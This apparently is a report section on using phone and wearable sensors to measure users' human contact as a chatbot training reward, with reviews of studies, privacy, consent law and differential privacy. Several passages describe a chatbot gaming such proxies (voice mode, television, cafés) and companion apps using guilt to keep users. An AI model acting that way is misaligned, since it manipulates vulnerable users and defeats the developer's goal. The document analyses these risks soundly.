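Bluetooth is the usual way to detect co-presence, or whether two people are physically near each other. Phones, watches, headphones and televisions broadcast identifiers over short distances, and a phone that scans for them can record each identifier, the time and the signal strength. Signals weaken with distance, so a strong one suggests that the other device is close. But walls and bodies also weaken signals, so a friend's phone in a back pocket can appear farther away than a stranger's laptop at the next table.

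Researchers separate friends from strangers by looking for devices that a phone detects repeatedly. Doryab and colleagues scored each device on how many days it appeared and how often it appeared on those days, put both figures on a common scale and added them. An algorithm then sorted the devices into two or three groups by score. The team assumed that the highest-scoring devices belonged to the student carrying the phone, the lowest-scoring to strangers, and any middle group to partners, roommates and classmates. That middle group could easily include a neighbor's television detected through a thin wall.

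Wu, Barczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Prediction of Real-Time Loneliness and Companionship Type Using Geosocial Features*, used finer measures with 129 students in Texas. The phones scanned for one minute, then paused for ten. For each device, the researchers calculated three shares:

- **Familiarity** is the number of times the phone detected the device, divided by the number of times it could have.
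- **Regularity in time** is the share of those detections that fell in the same 15-minute slot of the day.
- **Regularity in place** is the share that fell within 30 meters of the same spot.

A classmate from a weekly seminar would score high on both kinds of regularity, while a close friend whom the student meets at varying times and places would score low on both, even though the friend might be more familiar.

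These measures are necessary because the number of nearby devices alone is nearly useless as a measure of company. The average 15-minute window contained 67 different devices, far more than the number of people anyone would talk to in that time. On a crowded train, a phone can detect dozens of devices while its owner speaks to no one. Wu and colleagues found that students were more likely to feel lonely when more devices were nearby, perhaps because they were sitting among strangers. Students were also more likely to feel lonely when the nearby devices were ones they encountered only at fixed times or places, such as in a class.

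Qirtas and colleagues found four other studies that compared Bluetooth encounters with how people felt, and the results were mixed. One reported the same pattern as Wu and colleagues, another found no relationship with loneliness, and a third found a link with depression. The fourth combined Bluetooth with other sensors, so it provides little evidence about Bluetooth alone. We would expect such disagreement if the count mixes friends and strangers in proportions that depend on where people live and work. For example, a user's phone might detect more devices because they went to a party or because they had a longer commute.

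### Microphones

The microphone comes closest to detecting human contact, since most face-to-face contact involves talking. *Social Isolation and Serious Mental Illness* (Nepal, Pillai and colleagues, 2023) describes an app for people with schizophrenia and similar illnesses. The app checks for conversation during one minute out of every ten. One program detects whether anyone is speaking, and another decides whether the speech is a conversation. The app combines the result with location and asks the user to confirm it, for example that he was at home and around other people that afternoon. The first five participants confirmed the app's inference 75% of the time. The team later reported more than 85% in internal testing.

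The app can't detect whether the user took part in the conversation. This matters because most of the participants lived in care homes, where a resident can sit silently while others talk. The phone also has to be with its owner. One man left his at home to avoid losing it, so the app had no record of his outings until his coach persuaded him to carry it.

A watch solves part of this problem, since people usually keep it on. *SocialPulse* (Ahmed, Petz and colleagues, 2026) tested a smartwatch system that also checks for the wearer's own voice. The watch records 15 seconds of sound every 90 seconds and splits each recording into one-second pieces. A model trained on a wide range of sounds labels each piece, and the system looks for speech, laughter, whispering and similar signs of company. If at least half the pieces contain such signs, the system marks the start of a possible interaction,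 which lasts until a later recording lacks them. A separate model then estimates how much of the speech came from the wearer, and the system counts the episode as an interaction only if that share is at least 15%.

This last rule excludes most television, because viewers rarely talk for long while watching. It still counts conversations in which the wearer mostly listens, as in some meetings. Thirty-eight people used the system for about three days each. It detected 1,691 interactions, and the wearers confirmed about 77% of them. Of the confirmed ones, 81% took place in person and 16% by phone or video.

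The 77% is the share of detections that were right, so it doesn't count the conversations the watch missed, which might include a quiet dinner in a loud restaurant. Frequent recording helped the system catch 537 interactions of under three minutes that it would have missed by recording only every three minutes. After the trial, the team used the wearers' answers to train a faster model that judges each 15-second recording separately. It reached a balanced accuracy of 90%, the average of its accuracy on recordings with and without an interaction. Adding heart rate, movement and other sensors did not improve it.

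Ahmed and colleagues count phone and video calls as interactions, which is reasonable for most purposes but creates a problem for a chatbot developer. If a user talks aloud to a chatbot for 20 minutes, the watch picks up two voices taking turns normally, which would be very hard to distinguish from a call to a friend. A developer that trained on this data could end up rewarding its model for keeping people in voice mode, which is close to the opposite of what the developer wanted. The developer could remove its own voice sessions, because it knows when they took place, but it would not know about sessions with a competitor's chatbot.

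### Ten weeks of conversations at Dartmouth

The best-known data of this kind come from StudentLife, a 2013 project at Dartmouth College in which students carried phones that detected conversations for ten weeks. The software classified sound on the phone itself, so the researchers never received any audio. *Modeling social interaction dynamics measured with smartphone sensors* (Elmer and Lodder, 2022) used the data to test whether lonelier students had fewer or shorter conversations. The sample was 45 students from a mostly male computer science class.

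The phones detected 74,645 interactions, or about 27 per student per day, averaging ten minutes each. That is roughly four and a half hours of conversation per student per day, even though the data excluded lectures and classes. Some of these interactions were probably parts of the same conversation. Elmer and Lodder note that a phone in a backpack may lose the sound repeatedly, and each gap can split one long conversation into shorter ones.

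Before the ten weeks began, the students completed the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale. Elmer and Lodder separated intimate loneliness (lacking someone close), relational loneliness (lacking friends or a group to belong to) and collective loneliness (lacking common ground with the people around them). They then used a multistate survival model, which treats each student as either alone or in a conversation and estimates how likely she is to switch at any moment. These estimates measure how soon a student who is alone enters another conversation and how long her conversations last. The model also accounted for the time of day, weekends, recent conversations and recent phone use.

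None of the three kinds of loneliness was significantly related to how soon a student started another conversation. Relational loneliness was associated with shorter conversations. A student one point higher on its four-point scale was about 1.10 times as likely to leave at any given moment. But this was the only significant result out of six, and six independent tests have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one such result even if no real relationship exists. When Elmer and Lodder used the total loneliness score, it predicted neither how soon students started another conversation nor how long conversations lasted.

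One explanation is that a student can talk for hours a day and still feel lonely. Another is that a link exists, but a sample of 45 can reliably reveal only a fairly strong one. Earlier studies found that lonely people spend less time with others, but most relied on people's own reports of both, so mood may have inflated the link. The data can't show which explanation is right. Either way, a developer can't assume that a user whose phone detects more conversation has become less lonely.

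Detection errors could also have hidden a real link. Elmer and Lodder cite an earlier validation study in which people did not report 14% of the conversations the software detected. That study attributed the mismatch to sounds such as television. Some of the 14% may instead have been real conversations that people forgot, since diaries and phone logs of the same day often contain different interactions.

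The size of the error depends on a user's habits. A user who starts watching two hours of television every night would appear to have become more sociable, and a chatbot might earn a reward for recommending the series. A steady error of 14% would do little harm, because it would inflate everyone's total by a similar amount.

### Predicting loneliness without detecting contact

Many passive sensing studies train a model to predict a loneliness score from hundreds or thousands of features, without trying to detect contact. Some of the results look impressive, but they don't measure how well phone sensors detect contact.

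Doryab and colleagues extracted 77,805 features from students' phones and wristbands. They split the students into a more lonely and a less lonely group by their UCLA scores at the end of the semester. They trained a model on all students but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each student. The best version classified 80.2% of the students correctly. Putting everyone in the larger group would have been correct for about 57% or 58%.

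That version was the best of more than a hundred combinations of sensors, and choosing it after seeing the scores overstates how accurate it would be on new students. Using all the sensors together gave 74.1% accuracy. Bluetooth alone was right 55.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and the best combination left it out.

Doryab and colleagues also report 88.4% accuracy in predicting whether a student moved between the two groups over the semester, against 69.3% for always guessing "no change." These figures are hard to interpret because, according to the paper's text, only 13 of the 160 students changed groups. Always guessing "no change" would then have been right 92% of the time, more often than the model. The 69.3% baseline implies many more changes, and Doryab and colleagues do not explain the difference.

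Jafarlou, Azimi and colleagues (2024), in *Objective monitoring of loneliness levels using smart devices*, tried to predict loneliness at particular moments. For about two months, 30 students in California wore a smart ring and a smartwatch, and an app recorded how they used their phones. They rated their loneliness five times a day, producing about 7,300 ratings. The researchers labeled each rating as above or below the median and trained a model on 84 features to predict the label. The model was right 82% of the time with all three devices, 81% with the phone alone, 78% with the watch alone and 57% with the ring alone.

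The phone data included calls, messages, location, screen use and notifications from every kind of app. For one student, notifications from "lifestyle" apps, which included a mobile carrier's rewards app and a payment app, had a large influence on the predictions. Such a feature is fine for predicting loneliness, where only accuracy matters, but it would make a poor reward because training would push the chatbot toward whatever changed the notifications, whether or not the user saw anyone. Similarly, if a model learned that lonely students use their phones late at night, a chatbot could earn a reward by getting users to bed earlier, which might be good for them but wouldn't mean they had more human contact.

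Unlike most researchers, Wu and colleagues tested the detection of both loneliness and company on the same data. Their students reported how lonely they felt and whom they had been with during the previous 15 minutes. On average, the models had a 0.74 chance of rating a randomly chosen lonely moment above a randomly chosen moment without loneliness, where guessing would give 0.5. On the equivalent measure, they scored 0.71 for detecting whether a student was alone and 0.67 for detecting whether she was with friends, family or a partner.

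So the models were worst at detecting close company, which is probably what a chatbot developer would most want to reward. Bluetooth helped more than location in predicting loneliness, but location helped more in detecting company, even though Bluetooth is supposed to be the sensor that detects when people are together. Feeling lonely also overlapped with being alone less than one might expect. Students were with other people in 57% of the moments when they felt at least a little lonely.

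### Differences between people and changes within one

A sensor that is good at distinguishing sociable people from solitary ones can still be poor at detecting when a person has an unusually sociable week. For example, people who make many phone calls might be less lonely on average, perhaps because they have large families. But a particular user won't necessarily feel less lonely on a day when she makes two extra calls, and she may be making them because something has gone wrong.

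Researchers can separate these questions by splitting each measurement into the person's own average and how far a given day lies above or below it. Haucke and colleagues did this for 280 adults, who answered questions on their phones up to eight times a day and rated their loneliness each evening from 0 to 100.

People who reported longer social contact on average were less lonely, by about 5.5 points per standard deviation. People were also less lonely on days when they reported more contact than usual, by about 2.9 points per standard deviation. Call length recorded by the phone had no significant link to loneliness in either comparison. More time in messaging apps was associated with more loneliness in both.

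An exploratory analysis of the order of events suggests why, since people tended to use messaging apps more after they felt lonelier. A developer who counted messaging time as contact could therefore reward the model when its users felt worse. The study has limits, since it took place during the pandemic and recruited only people who felt lonely at least occasionally. Almost a third of the call and text data was also missing because some participants did not agree to share it. Mood could also explain part of the link between reported contact and loneliness, because the same person reported both.

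For a reward, changes within a person matter most, since a chatbot can hardly alter a user's circumstances. Doryab and colleagues' model mainly distinguishes one student from another. Jafarlou and colleagues come closer to measuring changes within a student. For each student, they trained their model on the earlier half of her data and on everyone else's, then tested it on the later half of hers. But if they labeled the ratings using the median of the whole group, the model could have scored well partly by learning which students were usually lonely. They rescaled each student's data to her own average, which makes this harder but doesn't rule it out.

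### What phones allow in 2026

Research apps can collect much more data than an ordinary chatbot app can. Wu and colleagues took their 129 students from a project with 1,058 participants. The other 929 had iPhones, and the project collected Bluetooth data and call logs only from Android phones. The studies by Haucke and colleagues and by Jafarlou and colleagues accepted only Android users. A developer that wanted the same data could not get it from a large share of its users, even if they all gave permission.

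Apple doesn't let ordinary iPhone apps read the call log or text messages. Android apps can request permission to read both, but Google generally allows this in its app store only for apps that need the access for their main purpose, such as the user's default calling or texting app. A chatbot probably wouldn't qualify.

With the user's permission, both systems let an app read the phone's location and scan for Bluetooth devices. They require separate permission to read location while the app is closed. Modern phones regularly change the identifiers they broadcast to prevent tracking, so a friend's phone may look like a new device at every visit, while a neighbor's television keeps the same identifier for years. This makes looking for repeated devices less reliable, at least for phones that don't have the developer's app installed.

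Microphone access also requires permission. Android and iOS both show an indicator on the screen while an app is recording, and both restrict recording in the background. Android also limits how often an app can wake up. Ahmed and colleagues note that it allows scheduled tasks only about once a minute, and as rarely as every 15 minutes when the device is saving power. A chatbot app on an ordinary phone can therefore get location fairly easily and sound with some difficulty, but it can hardly ever get calls and texts.

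AI wearables avoid some of these limits because they are designed to record. Bee, a wristband from a company that Amazon bought in 2025, transcribes and summarizes the conversations around its wearer. Friend is a pendant that listens throughout the day so that its AI companion can comment on what is happening. A transcript could include people discussing whose turn it was to cook, which would distinguish a family dinner from a television drama far better than sound alone. The device would also record everyone else at the table, who may not have agreed to it. None of the studies above tested such a device, so it may not measure contact more accurately.

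The SocialPulse watch did not store raw audio, but it stored spectrograms, which are detailed charts of how the pitch and loudness of sound change over time. Software can often reconstruct intelligible speech from spectrograms, so a system that discards its recordings may still keep what people said.

### Choosing among the sensors

*Sensor-Based Technologies for the Detection of Unwanted Loneliness in Older Adults*, a 2026 review, concludes that self-reports remain essential even though sensors can measure behavior continuously. The microphone studies suggest a practical way to combine the two. When the software detects a likely conversation, it can immediately ask the user whether one took place, while she still remembers. This gives the developer a better record than either method alone, but the measurement again depends partly on the user's answer.

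If a developer uses only one sensor, a microphone that checks for the user's own voice is probably the most accurate choice, and also the most intrusive. Location is much easier to collect but only distantly related to contact. All of the sensors can register an increase in contact when the user has no more company than before, and the chatbot can cause this by accident. For example, advice to work in a café instead of at home would by itself raise several of the features below.

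| Sensor | What it picks up | What it misses or gets wrong | How easily it could rise without real contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Time at home, places visited, daily routine | Guests at home; trips alone | Very easily: the user runs errands or works in a café |
| Call and text logs | Ordinary calls and texts, their length, and the number of different contacts | Calls in messaging apps; everything in person | Fairly easily: the user switches from WhatsApp to ordinary calls, or waits on hold |
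| Bluetooth | Nearby devices, how often they return, and signal strength | Friends whose phones change identifiers; whether anyone speaks | Very easily: the user takes a crowded train |
| Microphone, any conversation | Speech near the phone | Silent company; whether the user takes part | Easily: the user turns on the television or sits near other people's talk |
| Microphone, user's own voice required | Speech that includes the user | Company in which the user says little; conversations between recordings | Less easily, except by talking aloud to a chatbot |

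## Privacy and consent for users and the people around them

Even crude methods of detecting social contact reveal largely unrelated information about users, and some of the data are about other people. Before collecting any of it, a developer has to know what the data would expose, what users can validly consent to, and how little data the training needs.

### What the data reveal besides contact

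Call records can reveal a person's illness even if they don't include what was said. *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell, 2016) examined the call and text records of 823 volunteers. One volunteer had a long call with a cardiology group, short calls with a laboratory and a pharmacy, and several calls to a hotline for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. The researchers worked out the diagnosis from just the numbers and times.

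Location data can show that someone goes to a mosque every Friday or a fertility clinic every other Tuesday. Deleting names doesn't make the data anonymous, because few people share the same movements. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues analyzed 15 months of phone location data from 1.5 million people. Four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them.

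Bluetooth scans reveal relationships. If a phone detects the same device every night for a year and then never again, its owner has probably broken up with someone. If both devices belong to men, the scans also suggest the owner's sexuality. Sometimes the presence of an app on the phone is enough to suggest it. When Norway's data protection authority fined the dating app Grindr in 2021, it treated the fact that someone used Grindr as sensitive information about sexual orientation.

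A chatbot can learn a user's routine without any sensors. In *Graphing the Everyday*, Jayasiriwardene, Mountford and colleagues (2026) tested a voice assistant that asks people about their day. Software extracts events, places and free time from the answers and adds them to a map of the user's routine that persists between conversations. The map is meant to identify good moments for health advice, but it would also show when someone is usually home alone. The 16 participants were willing to correct the map's mistakes once they could see it, which is a good reason to show users whatever a system has inferred about them.

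Such inferences can also be wrong. A man who drives his mother to dialysis three times a week could be mistaken for a kidney patient, and he can't correct the mistake if he doesn't know about it.

### Who could misuse it

The company that develops the AI has the easiest access to this data. If it knows which users have no plans for Saturday, it could send notifications from their AI companion when they would be hardest to ignore. It could also sell the data. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the online therapy service BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million over charges that it had shared users' health information with Facebook and other advertising companies after promising to keep it private.

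A company that keeps its privacy promises may still lose ownership of the data. Character.AI's parent company entered bankruptcy in 2026, and in October of that year 40 attorneys general asked for protections in any sale of its business. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that the company holds private conversations about users' mental health, relationships and emotional struggles. The attorneys general were worried that a buyer could reverse the safety measures Character.AI had adopted voluntarily. A record of users' offline social contact would also be an asset in such a sale.

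Hackers can use intimate data for blackmail. After someone broke into the Finnish psychotherapy company Vastaamo, a blackmailer wrote to patients individually in 2020 and threatened to publish their therapy notes. Users may also not learn of a breach quickly. According to Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule*, the FTC has rescinded a policy that required health apps and smart devices to warn users about breaches of their medical data.

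An abusive partner is a different kind of threat because he may know the user's passcode. *“A Stalker's Paradise”* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018), which draws on accounts from survivors of abuse and the professionals who help them, found that abusers often need no technical skill because they use the ordinary interface of a victim's phone or accounts. Many abusers also try to cut their partners off from friends, and such a man could learn what he wanted to know from a weekly summary such as "You saw three people this week." Encryption would not stop him if he could unlock the phone.

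Courts and governments can also demand data. In two recent cases, the US Department of Justice used grand jury subpoenas to seek information from hospitals about transgender patients, and federal judges blocked both attempts. Law360's *NY Judge Halts DOJ Bid For Trans Youth Medical Records* reports that one judge held that the investigation did not outweigh the patients' privacy. But US law protects hospital records more strongly than most app data. A location log that shows weekly visits to the same clinic might get less protection, and a spouse's lawyer might ask for it in a divorce.

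A court can also stop a company from deleting data, so not collecting data is the only sure way for a company to avoid handing it over. In 2025 a judge in the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones it would normally have deleted, and the order lasted for months.

### Friends, relatives and strangers

A user can agree to share data about her own social life, but not her sister's. If the sister's number appears in five users' call logs, the company can learn who her friends are and when she is awake, even if she has never used a chatbot. A Bluetooth scan picks up the neighbors' devices through the wall, and a microphone picks up everyone at the table, including a friend telling the others that she is pregnant.

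In studies where participants wear the Electronically Activated Recorder, they can usually listen to their recordings and delete any they don't want researchers to hear. This is good practice and protects the wearer, but it protects friends only if the wearer thinks of them. Many US states, including California and Washington, generally require everyone in a private conversation to agree to being recorded, so one user's consent may not be enough to make the recording legal.

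Replacing phone numbers with hashes, as developers often propose, gives weak protection. A hash is a scrambled code that can't be directly reversed, but there are only about ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, so anyone who knows the scrambling method can run them all through it and look up the matches. It is safer for each phone to scramble the numbers with its own secret key, which never leaves the phone. The app can still recognize that the user called the same person twice, but the company can't match that person across users. For more privacy, the phone could keep only a label such as "relative."

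A questionnaire avoids most of these privacy problems. A user can answer "On how many days did you spend time with someone?" without giving the company anyone's name, phone number or voice. Sensors can catch conversations that users forget, but it is hard to justify recording an unwilling friend to correct a weekly count by one day.

### What valid consent requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has the most detailed rules on consent, and they are a sensible standard elsewhere too. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. For especially sensitive data, such as health information, it must also be explicit.

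A developer first has to say why it wants the data. "To improve our services" is too vague, because users wouldn't guess that it means training a chatbot to influence how often they see their friends. The request should say this directly. If the developer also wants to use the data for academic research or to personalize the chatbot's replies to them, it should ask about each use separately, since users may accept one and not another.

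The user then needs a real choice. The app should offer "no" as prominently as "yes," leave every box unticked by default, and ask for location access separately from microphone access. If she refuses, it should not ask again every morning until she agrees.

Users who refuse to share their offline social activity must still be able to use the chatbot, which can answer questions about tax or heartbreak without knowing whom they had lunch with. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that users must be free to refuse data processing that a service doesn't need without having to give up the service entirely. The court allowed Meta to offer an equivalent alternative, if necessary for an appropriate fee. A fee would be awkward here, though, because the people with the least company may also have little money.

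Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. A user who turned on sharing with one tap shouldn't have to email a privacy office to turn it off.

Withdrawing is simple for a user until the company has trained a model on her reports. The company can stop collecting her data, delete her records and leave her out of the next round of training. But training on her reports, along with those of thousands of other people, makes small changes to billions of the model's parameters, and nobody can simply subtract her share. The company could retrain from an earlier version without her data, which is expensive. Researchers are also developing machine unlearning methods, which try to remove the influence of particular examples, but for large models these are mostly approximate.

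Under the GDPR, a user who withdraws consent does not make earlier use of her data unlawful. She can ask the company to erase her personal data, so it matters whether the model still contains any. The EU's data protection authorities concluded in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that a developer who claims the model is anonymous has to show that people can't extract the data from it. People probably can't extract a single measure of social activity, such as "four days". The conversation that the company rewarded because of that number is a greater risk, since language models can memorize text.

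If the original consent was invalid, a developer may have to delete the model as well as the data. In 2021 the FTC made the photo app Everalbum delete users' photos and the facial recognition models it had built with them. A chatbot trained on data about users' social contact would be much more expensive to delete. A developer could reduce the problem by holding each week's data for two weeks before training on it, so that users have time to change their minds, and by telling them plainly that after this point it can delete their records but not their influence on the model.

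### Can a dependent user refuse?

Asking for consent assumes that the user feels able to refuse. Someone who uses a chatbot twice a week for recipes probably can, but the developer most wants data from users who talk to an AI companion every night and have nobody else to talk to. These users may worry that refusing will offend the companion or lead the company to take it away.

The GDPR's preamble warns against relying on consent when there is a clear imbalance between the two sides, and regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employers. No rule treats emotional dependence on a chatbot in the same way, but the reasoning applies fairly well, because a dependent user fears losing her main source of comfort much as an employee fears losing her income.

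Developers should ask for consent to track offline social activity on an ordinary settings screen, in the company's own voice, rather than through the chatbot. A companion that says it would love to know more about a user's day is not a neutral source of information about data sharing. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how companion apps responded when users said goodbye, and found that more than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something. A chatbot that can do this can also make users uncomfortable about refusing to share their data.

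Excluding dependent users would arguably be paternalistic, since many of them understand what they are agreeing to and some would like help with seeing more people. It would also mean training the chatbot mostly on users who don't need the help. A reasonable compromise is to let dependent users take part but make refusal visibly harmless. For example, the app could guarantee that the companion's memory and personality won't change whatever they choose, then ask again outside the conversation a month later and treat silence as a no. If nearly all of the heaviest users agree while many light users refuse, the developer should suspect that the heavy users didn't feel free to refuse.

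### How many people agree to share

Most evidence on people's willingness to share data comes from survey researchers, who ask for it for science. Wenz, Jäckle and Couper (2019), in *Willingness to use mobile technologies for data collection in a probability household panel*, asked members of a long-running British survey whether they would do various data collection tasks. About 65% of smartphone users were willing to take photos or scan barcodes, around 39% to share their location, and around 28% to install an app that tracked how they used their phone. People seem more comfortable when they decide each time what to send.

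Keusch, Struminskaya and colleagues (2019), in *Willingness to Participate in Passive Mobile Data Collection*, described imaginary studies involving passive data collection to 1,947 German smartphone users, and on average about 35% were willing to take part. Respondents were more willing when the study paid more, was shorter, was sponsored by a university or let them switch the app off temporarily.

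Fewer people agree to data collection when the request is real than when it is hypothetical. For *Collecting Survey and Smartphone Sensor Data With an App* (2020), Kreuter, Haas and colleagues invited members of a German panel to install a research app, with payment, and about one in six did. Installation was the main hurdle. Those who installed the app could turn each type of data collection on or off, and most people allowed most types.

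Refusals in Haucke and colleagues' study showed that call logs are sensitive even for people who have already joined a study. There is much less evidence on microphones and Bluetooth in ordinary products, and none of these studies asked people to let a company train a chatbot on their social lives. A developer might get more people to agree because its users already trust the app, or fewer because it isn't a university. In either case, it should expect a minority to agree, and that minority may differ from other users in ways that bias the reward signal.

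### European law in December 2026

The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include health, religion, political opinions, ethnicity, sex life and sexual orientation. A company may process these only if an exception applies, and the realistic one for a chatbot developer is explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data can fall into these categories if it reveals such information indirectly, in a case where a partner's name could reveal someone's sexual orientation. Location and Bluetooth records could reveal sensitive information just as easily.

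It is less clear whether "days with contact" counts as health data. On its own, a number from 0 to 7 is weak evidence about anyone's health. But a developer that collects it because isolation harms mental health, and stores it with a loneliness score, will struggle to argue that it is unrelated to health. Treating the whole record as sensitive would be prudent.

The rules may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would make it easier to train AI on personal data. The member states agreed on their position on October 21, 2026. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), they want the GDPR to state that companies can develop and operate AI on the basis of "legitimate interest." A company could then use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effects on the people concerned, who could still object.

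This exception would probably not help with a contact signal. The member states would allow special categories of data in AI training only where they turn up incidentally, not where a company collects them on purpose. A developer who asks users how lonely they are is clearly collecting such data on purpose. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if that were technically impossible, keep them out of the model's output and away from third parties. A Council of the EU paper on the Commission's original proposal describes the same limit, an exception only for a company that "does not aim to process" such data.

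Tracking through phone sensors also falls under the EU's ePrivacy rules, which generally require a company to get consent before reading information from someone's device. KIberblick reports that the member states would keep this principle but allow exceptions, such as for providing a service the user has expressly asked for. An app that helps users keep a diary of their social lives might qualify for this exception when providing the diary, but probably not when using the diary to train a chatbot.

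None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its position around February 2027 and then has to negotiate with the member states and the Commission. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the member states have also rejected the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data. For now, and probably afterward, a developer who wants to train on data about European users' social contact should assume that it needs explicit consent.

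Even with consent, EU law limits what the trained chatbot may do. Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that distort people's behavior in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, if they do so through manipulative or deceptive techniques or by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Amendments in force since July 2026 delayed other parts of the Act but, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), kept its main provisions.

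These bans are clearly not meant to stop a chatbot from encouraging a user to call her sister. But if training on contact taught a chatbot to make users feel guilty for staying in, or to urge a woman to reconcile with a violent partner because evenings with him count as contact, the harm could be serious. The bans cover a system's effects as well as its objectives, so it would not be enough for the developer to say it never intended this. It is unclear whether loneliness counts as a "specific social situation", but many lonely users would be covered because of their age or a disability.

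### American law in December 2026

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so the rules depend on the state. The most relevant state law for contact data is Washington's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in 2024. It covers information that identifies someone's physical or mental health, including health information that a company infers from other data. If a developer uses location and call logs to estimate that a user is depressed, the estimate is health data even though the logs might not be.

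A company needs consent to collect such data unless the data are necessary to provide something the user has asked for. It needs separate consent to share them. It can't obtain consent through general terms of use or deceptive design. The law also covers people who are not the company's customers, so a bystander in Seattle could have rights over what an app inferred about her. Individuals can sue over violations.

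California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a protocol for users at risk of suicide. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, point out that the law defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do. A chatbot sold as a general assistant may therefore be covered if it responds in a humanlike way, can sustain a relationship over many conversations and can meet someone's social needs.

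Governor Gavin Newsom signed the second of these laws, Adam's Law (SB 1119), in September 2026, and most of its duties begin in July 2027. Operators will have to determine every user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone. For children, they will have to turn off push notifications and lasting conversational memory by default, which would disable most diary prompts and prevent the chatbot from asking on Sunday about a plan mentioned on Friday. Operators that allow children will also have to assess risks such as psychological harm and invasion of privacy before releasing a substantially changed chatbot. Training a chatbot on human contact could well count as a substantial change. Training only on adults would be simplest, but confirming who is an adult may require a face scan or an identity document.

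Neither law sets rules on rewarding chatbots for their users' human contact, and the federal government hasn't either. In September 2025 the FTC ordered several companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they evaluate the safety of companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The orders also cover user engagement and internal governance, according to DLA Piper (2025), which notes that such inquiries often take years to produce a report. The inquiry is a study, but the FTC can use what it learns to open cases.

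The FTC has since gone further. In October 2026 it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, though these were not specifically about companions (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). In August 2026 it finalized orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which will pay $930,000 over charges that they made false claims about an "Active Listening" marketing service (FTC, 2026). The FTC's power to act against deception is the most immediate constraint on a chatbot developer, because it means that a consent screen promising that audio never leaves the phone has to be accurate.

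### Keeping the data on the phone

The most effective protection is not to send the data. The phone can run the conversation detector itself, as the StudentLife phones did, then delete the sound and any spectrograms within seconds and keep only a record such as "conversation, 12 minutes."

The phone can then reduce its record to a weekly total. The company receives only a number, such as 4 if the user had contact on four days, instead of a list of places, times and devices. This removes the clinic, the mosque and the sister's number, but the total can still reveal private information. A user whose total drops from 6 to 0, for example, has probably fallen ill or lost someone. A partner who can unlock the phone could also read the detailed record, so the phone should delete that record as soon as it has the total.

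Some uses need more than a total. A developer might want a model that predicts from sensor data whether someone had company, and training it normally means collecting the sensor data in one place. Federated learning avoids this:

1. The company sends the current model to many phones.
2. Each phone improves the model slightly using its own data.
3. The phones send back only their changes to the model, and the company averages them into a new version.

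Federated learning keeps the raw data on each phone, but the model updates that the phone sends to the server can reveal some of them. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han reconstructed training images and text from such updates. Developers therefore often add secure aggregation, which encrypts the updates so that the server can read only the sum from many phones. Federated learning also suits small models better than large ones, because a phone can train a contact detector overnight but not the full chatbot.

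### Adding noise to each report

Even a weekly total reveals something about the user. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from it by adding random noise. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values give more privacy. Changing the true total changes the probability of any particular report by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 1 that factor is about 2.7, so someone who sees the report can't be confident of the true total.

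Suppose that each user reports days with contact, from 0 to 7. The phone draws a random number from a Laplace distribution, which is centered on zero and has a sharp peak and long tails, and adds it to the true count before sending. The noise has to be large enough to hide the biggest possible difference between two users, which is 7 days, so its scale is 7/ε. The standard deviation of Laplace noise is √2 times its scale:

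SD for one user = √2 × 7/ε ≈ 9.9/ε days

At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 9.9 days on a scale from 0 to 7. A user who saw friends on four days might send −6 or 15. If one user had contact every day and another had none, the second would still send the higher number about 28% of the time, so a developer can't use one user's weekly number to reward the chatbot.

Averages are much better, because independent errors tend to cancel out. The SD of an average falls with the square root of the number of users, so for 10,000 users it is 9.9/√10,000, or about 0.1 day.

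| ε | Largest change in probability | Noise SD for one user | Noise SD for the average of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 19.8 days | 0.20 day |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 9.9 days | 0.10 day |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 4.9 days | 0.05 day |
| 10 | about 22,000 times | 1.0 day | 0.01 day |

An individual report becomes useful only near the bottom of the table, where the privacy guarantee is almost meaningless. Strong privacy therefore rules out individual rewards but leaves group averages usable. The developer could give one version of the chatbot to 10,000 users and another to a different 10,000, then compare the two averages. The noise in the difference would have an SD of about 0.14 days, so the comparison could detect a difference of half a day a week but not a tenth of a day. The developer should average the reports as they arrive, including impossible values such as −6 and 15. Changing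 these to 0 and 7 first would pull both averages toward the middle of the scale and hide part of the difference.

A developer could greatly reduce the noise by collecting the true counts and adding noise only to the average. At ε = 1, the noise would then have an SD of about 0.001 day. But the developer would hold everyone's real answers, and a hacker or a court could obtain them. Secure aggregation can offer much of the same accuracy without this risk, though it requires a more complicated system.

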